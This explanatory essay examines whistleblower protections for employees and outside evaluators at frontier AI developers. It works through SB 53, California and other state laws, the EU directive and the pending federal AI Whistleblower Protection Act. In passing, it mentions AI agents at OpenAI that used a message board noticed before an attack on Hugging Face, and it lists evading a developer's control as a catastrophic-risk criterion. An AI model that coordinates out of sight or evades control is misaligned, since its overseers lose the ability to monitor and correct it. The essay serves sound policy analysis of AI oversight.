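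Some problems are visible only in the details, so a company could clear one small group of safety reviewers for all restricted projects. The group should include a virologist and a security specialist, and its members should be free to compare what they see in different projects. At OpenAI, two groups had separately noticed the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack, and a reviewer who heard from both might have connected the reports.

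A reviewer who can see everything is an attractive target for spies. The company can limit the damage a spy could do by giving reviewers the test results and safety plans but no copy of the weights, and by showing them a training method only when a particular risk depends on it. Reviewers also need protection from their own managers, because a reviewer may hesitate to object to a launch if the executive in charge of it can remove her clearance.

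### Outsiders with access

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see the details without owning its shares or hoping for a promotion there. METR found new weaknesses after only three weeks at Anthropic.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for this to become normal practice in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. There seems to be no public account yet of which evaluators have started work at either company, what they can read, or whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes.

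The terms of outside evaluators' access matter more than how many of them work in the company's offices. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, it asked them to look at a single week, which left out the early warnings. An evaluator who works in the building but can read only what the company selects would have the same problem every day. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

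The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed its own inspectors at nuclear plants for decades. They report to the commission, can go anywhere in the plant, and must move to another site within seven years so that they don't get too close to the plant's staff. An AI developer that has only made a voluntary promise of access can end an evaluator's access at any time. It could make the promise more credible by signing a fixed-term contract and letting the evaluator say publicly when the company refuses a request for information.

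An employee can also look for advice outside the company. AIWI recommends speaking to a lawyer before raising a concern, even internally, and lists lawyers who work for free. That is good advice for someone who suspects fraud or has already received a warning. A tester with a question about a strange result and nine days before a launch should probably ask the virologist first, because consulting a lawyer would be slow.

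Lawyers also can't judge whether fourteen dangerous answers indicate a real danger or a fault in the test. AIWI has offered a service called Third Opinion, which passes an insider's question to independent experts and asks her to leave out anything confidential. The tester could ask what might make a model wrongly appear to give useful answers to a third of the questions in a test like this. The experts could suggest what to check, but without seeing the test.

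## What the law protects, and what is known of its effect

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so a lawyer advising the tester with the fourteen dangerous answers would ask which law the company had broken. Some newer laws also cover reports of dangers that aren't illegal, but they strictly limit who may report them and to whom.

### Dangers that break no law

No federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies by default, as LawAI explains. Congress has protected them one industry at a time. For example, the law protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, even if the railway hasn't broken a rule.

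The law also protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency planned to take marshals off many long flights, shortly after it had warned of a hijacking plot. He told a reporter, members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan. It later dismissed him for the disclosure. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that he could claim whistleblower protection, although he had gone to the press.

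An employee of a private AI developer who did the same would have no equivalent federal right. She might win a lawsuit under judge-made rules against dismissals that violate public policy, but these rules vary by state, and even lawyers often can't predict how a court will apply them.

### Listed and private companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they only tell a supervisor. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its staff generally don't have it.

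The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and offers employees twice their lost pay, but only if they report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him because he hadn't told the SEC.

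As a result, an OpenAI employee who suspects the company is misleading investors has a legal reason to write to the SEC before telling her manager. Companies that want to hear about problems first have as much reason to dislike this as employees do.

Like the SEC rule against impeding reports, both laws have little to offer someone whose concern is purely about safety.

### What California added in 2026

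California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is much broader. It protects employees on any team, but only when they report a suspected violation of a federal, state or local law. They can report it to the government or to someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and partly fills this gap. The full text is in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to developers that have trained, or intend to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

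Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester qualifies, and so should a security engineer who guards the model weights, but accountants and most programmers who build products don't. An earlier draft covered more people. LawAI described it as protecting employees and contractors of frontier developers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

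A catastrophic risk has to be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
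- evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester's virus would probably fit, unless the company could show that the same information was already available elsewhere. The Tumbler Ridge shooting wouldn't have fit, even if the act had been in force when OpenAI's staff discussed the account. LawAI objected to a similar list in the draft because it left out a model that helps terrorists attack people with ordinary explosives.

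A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law's list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside experts.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, excluding any officer or director from reports in which they are accused.

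A rule like this could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when directors learned of an unapproved GPT-4 test because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. An employee could have filed a report knowing that it would reach the board. But a quarterly report can still reach the board two months after a launch.

Under the act, an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief. An honest employee who badly misreads a test could therefore be entitled to report her concern but not be protected from retaliation for doing so.

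If she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This requirement helps employees in cases like the tester's, where an employer can easily find some fault in their work.

A court can also issue an order before the trial, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. For someone with unvested shares, an early order could be worth more than damages. If the company dismisses the tester in early February and a judge reinstates her two weeks later, she may still be there when her shares vest in March. The judge must also consider whether her dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence.

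The act's financial penalties are weaker. A large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Semafor reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was taking in $25 billion a year, which is $1 million every 21 minutes.

Developers also have to tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or a yearly written reminder. Luskin (2025) counted this among the act's useful features in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The requirement could matter a good deal, since many Americans in Outten & Golden's survey didn't know what government whistleblower programmes offered.

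### An engineer who finds a hidden result

A software engineer who maintains the company's dashboards comes across the raw results of the biology test. The model gave fourteen dangerous answers, but the company's public report lists one. The safety framework allows two.

The engineer isn't responsible for safety risks, so SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't cover her. The company doesn't have to give her access to the anonymous channel or monthly updates. But SB 53 forbids large developers from misleading the public about their compliance with their frameworks. The false number is probably a violation, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports one. SB 53 explicitly leaves that protection in place, so Winshell's headline calling the protections an "illusion" is too strong for her case.

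She is in a worse position if the company tells the truth.

| What the company does | Law that protects the safety tester | Law that protects the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a false result | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| Publishes the true result but breaks its own safety framework | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| Publishes the true result and breaks no rule | SB 53, if the danger is catastrophic | Neither |

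This makes the wording of a developer's framework important for whistleblowers. If a framework allows a model at most two dangerous answers, anyone on the staff can report fourteen as a violation. But an employee may have no violation to report if the framework promises only a "strong attempt" to keep risks low. Replacing fixed limits with judgment therefore also reduces the staff's legal protection, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

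Safety staff can fall outside SB 53 too. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot isn't on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks, so she would probably need to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some law to benefit from California's rules on proof.

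### New York and Illinois

Other states' general whistleblower laws give the engineer more protection. LawAI points to Illinois, where the statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no threshold of 50 victims and does not require her to work on safety. This protection already applies to AI developers' staff in Illinois, regardless of what the state's AI measure, SB 315, adds for whistleblowers.

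New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, similarly covers employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report such a danger to a supervisor or a public body. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators apparently dropped a whistleblower section from an earlier draft before passing the act in June 2025, though the state has amended the act since then.

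But most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so many of the people who know most about dangerous models work under the narrower rules.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects workers on every team, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered a penalty, the employer must prove that the penalty had another cause.

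Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It still covers only reports about lawbreaking, but the AI Act makes more conduct unlawful. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks to public health and safety, so releasing a model with a serious, uncorrected danger could be a breach even if the company hides nothing. The maximum fine for these developers is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $25 billion in revenue, that is $750 million.

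An engineer in Dublin who found the hidden test result could therefore report it internally or go straight to an authority. She could also go to the press if the authority failed to act in time, or if she had good reason to think the public was in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 offers a comparable right to go to the press.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, but the directive's rules against retaliation take effect through the national laws of EU countries, which a Californian court may not apply to an American employment contract.

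### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

It covers reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is any lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

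People could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or act. A law like this would probably have protected the memo on weak security that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's directors, but not the document he shared with three outside researchers.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract, including an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration first, could waive these rights.

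The bill has gained support but has not passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists a letter from 22 groups to the committee responsible for the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and seems to have still been pending in early December.

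If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The protection could also pass as part of a larger law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

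### When has a company failed to respond?

Even the bill's supporters have criticised the words "appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence.

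This slightly overstates the burden, because the bill also protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that a violation has occurred. She could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected.

Timing creates a bigger problem. When the tester first tells her manager about the fourteen answers, the company hasn't had a chance to respond, so it can hardly have failed to respond. Her first report might be unprotected, even though it is the one most likely to stop the launch. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, which would solve this problem too.

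They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As it stands, reporting a false statement that violates only SB 53 wouldn't count as reporting an AI violation unless the case also involved a danger the company had mishandled.

The definition of a security vulnerability, by contrast, is too broad, since it could include a server-room door that doesn't lock. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report the door and then claim retaliation. She would still have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, but Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume this if she is dismissed within 90 days of reporting, as they do under another California law. The presumption would help honest employees whose managers hide their motives, but it would work better with a narrower definition.

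### Trade secrets

The bill limits the risk to trade secrets by not protecting disclosures to the press or the public. But it would let an employee take secrets to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices differ greatly in how well they can understand or protect a technical document. LawAI recommends a designated government office for such reports, partly to reassure companies, but the bill doesn't create one.

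California's SB 53 deals with part of the problem by exempting employees' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. It also requires officials who pass a report to another part of government to give strong consideration to trade secrets and security.

The federal bill may also leave employees unprotected. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, while the existing federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials applies only to suspected violations of law. If the tester has to describe a secret training method to explain a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and therefore outside the bill's protection. A court might well reject this argument, but she couldn't be sure in advance. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

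### Contractors, visas and shares

Outside evaluators are harder to protect than ordinary contractors. A METR researcher who tests a developer's model works for METR, and the developer may pay neither her nor METR. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill wouldn't protect her against the developer. They propose protecting anyone given access to a developer's non-public system by that developer under a written agreement.

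This would matter more if developers embedded evaluators in their offices, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. However, a developer may invite fewer evaluators if ending their access could lead to a lawsuit. A law requiring outside evaluation would avoid this problem because developers couldn't refuse to invite any evaluators.

The bill covers foreign employees, but it doesn't protect their right to stay in the country. An engineer on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. The Department of Labor could spend 180 days on her complaint. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work while their cases continue.

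How courts would treat unvested shares is also uncertain. Dismissal would cost the tester $900,000 in unvested shares and $100,000 in pay. Double back pay would be $200,000 if a court counts only salary, and $2 million if it also counts the shares. A court might make up the difference by awarding damages for the shares or restoring her job in time for them to vest. But Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled, and they want the bill to name equity explicitly. That change could matter more than doubling back pay to an employee deciding whether to speak.

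### Rewards need a fine

S. 1792 offers whistleblowers no rewards, as Legal 500 points out. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, but only when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. It has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold, an average of about $5 million each.

A similar programme has worked for a safety problem. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the American road safety regulator in 2016 that the company was mishandling defects in its engines. Hyundai dismissed him. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties over their recalls and paid $81 million in cash, and in 2021 the regulator gave Kim about $24 million, or 30 per cent of the cash paid.

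But American carmakers must by law recall unsafe cars and can face a large fine if they don't. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model may have broken no comparable rule. Even where SB 53 applies, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so a 30 per cent award would be $300,000, less than a third of what the tester stands to lose. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, the penalty would have to be more than $1 million, and she would earn nothing for reporting a single violation.

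Employees of AI developers can sometimes use existing whistleblower reward programmes. The SEC has settled with two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI, but the penalties totalled $400,000, too little to qualify for a whistleblower award. If a developer lied about a model's safety to win a government contract, an employee could sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and receive part of the money recovered. Both routes reward people for exposing a lie, so they offer nothing to a tester whose company is honest about a danger but handles it carelessly.

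### How often anyone has used these laws

It is too early to measure what the new AI rules have achieved. California's Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed under SB 53, but the first isn't due until 2027. In the EU, protection for reports about the AI Act had applied for only four months by December 2026.

The way Sarbanes-Oxley was applied in its first years is a reason not to judge these laws by their texts. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 or so whistleblower cases under the act, according to a complaint by two of the legislators who wrote it, which Gitau and colleagues cite. In many of these cases, the department decided that the act didn't cover the employee because she worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the act in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014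 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee could cause similar disputes. For example, a programmer who spends one day a month repairing a safety filter won't know until a judge decides whether she is responsible for "addressing" risk.

The Attorney General's summaries will also be hard to interpret. If the first one lists only three reports, developers may be fixing problems after internal complaints, or employees may be afraid to use the hotline or have never heard of it. Reports that stay within a company won't appear in the summaries.

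Developers could supply better evidence, because SB 53 treats safety staff differently from other engineers at the same company. A developer could count the concerns each group raised in 2025, before the act applied, and again in 2026. If concerns rose from 20 to 40 among safety staff and stayed at 20 among other engineers, the act would be one plausible cause. The developer would need to rule out others, such as having more dangerous models to test in 2026. It also couldn't assign anonymous reports to either group unless the reporting form asked what kind of work the sender did.
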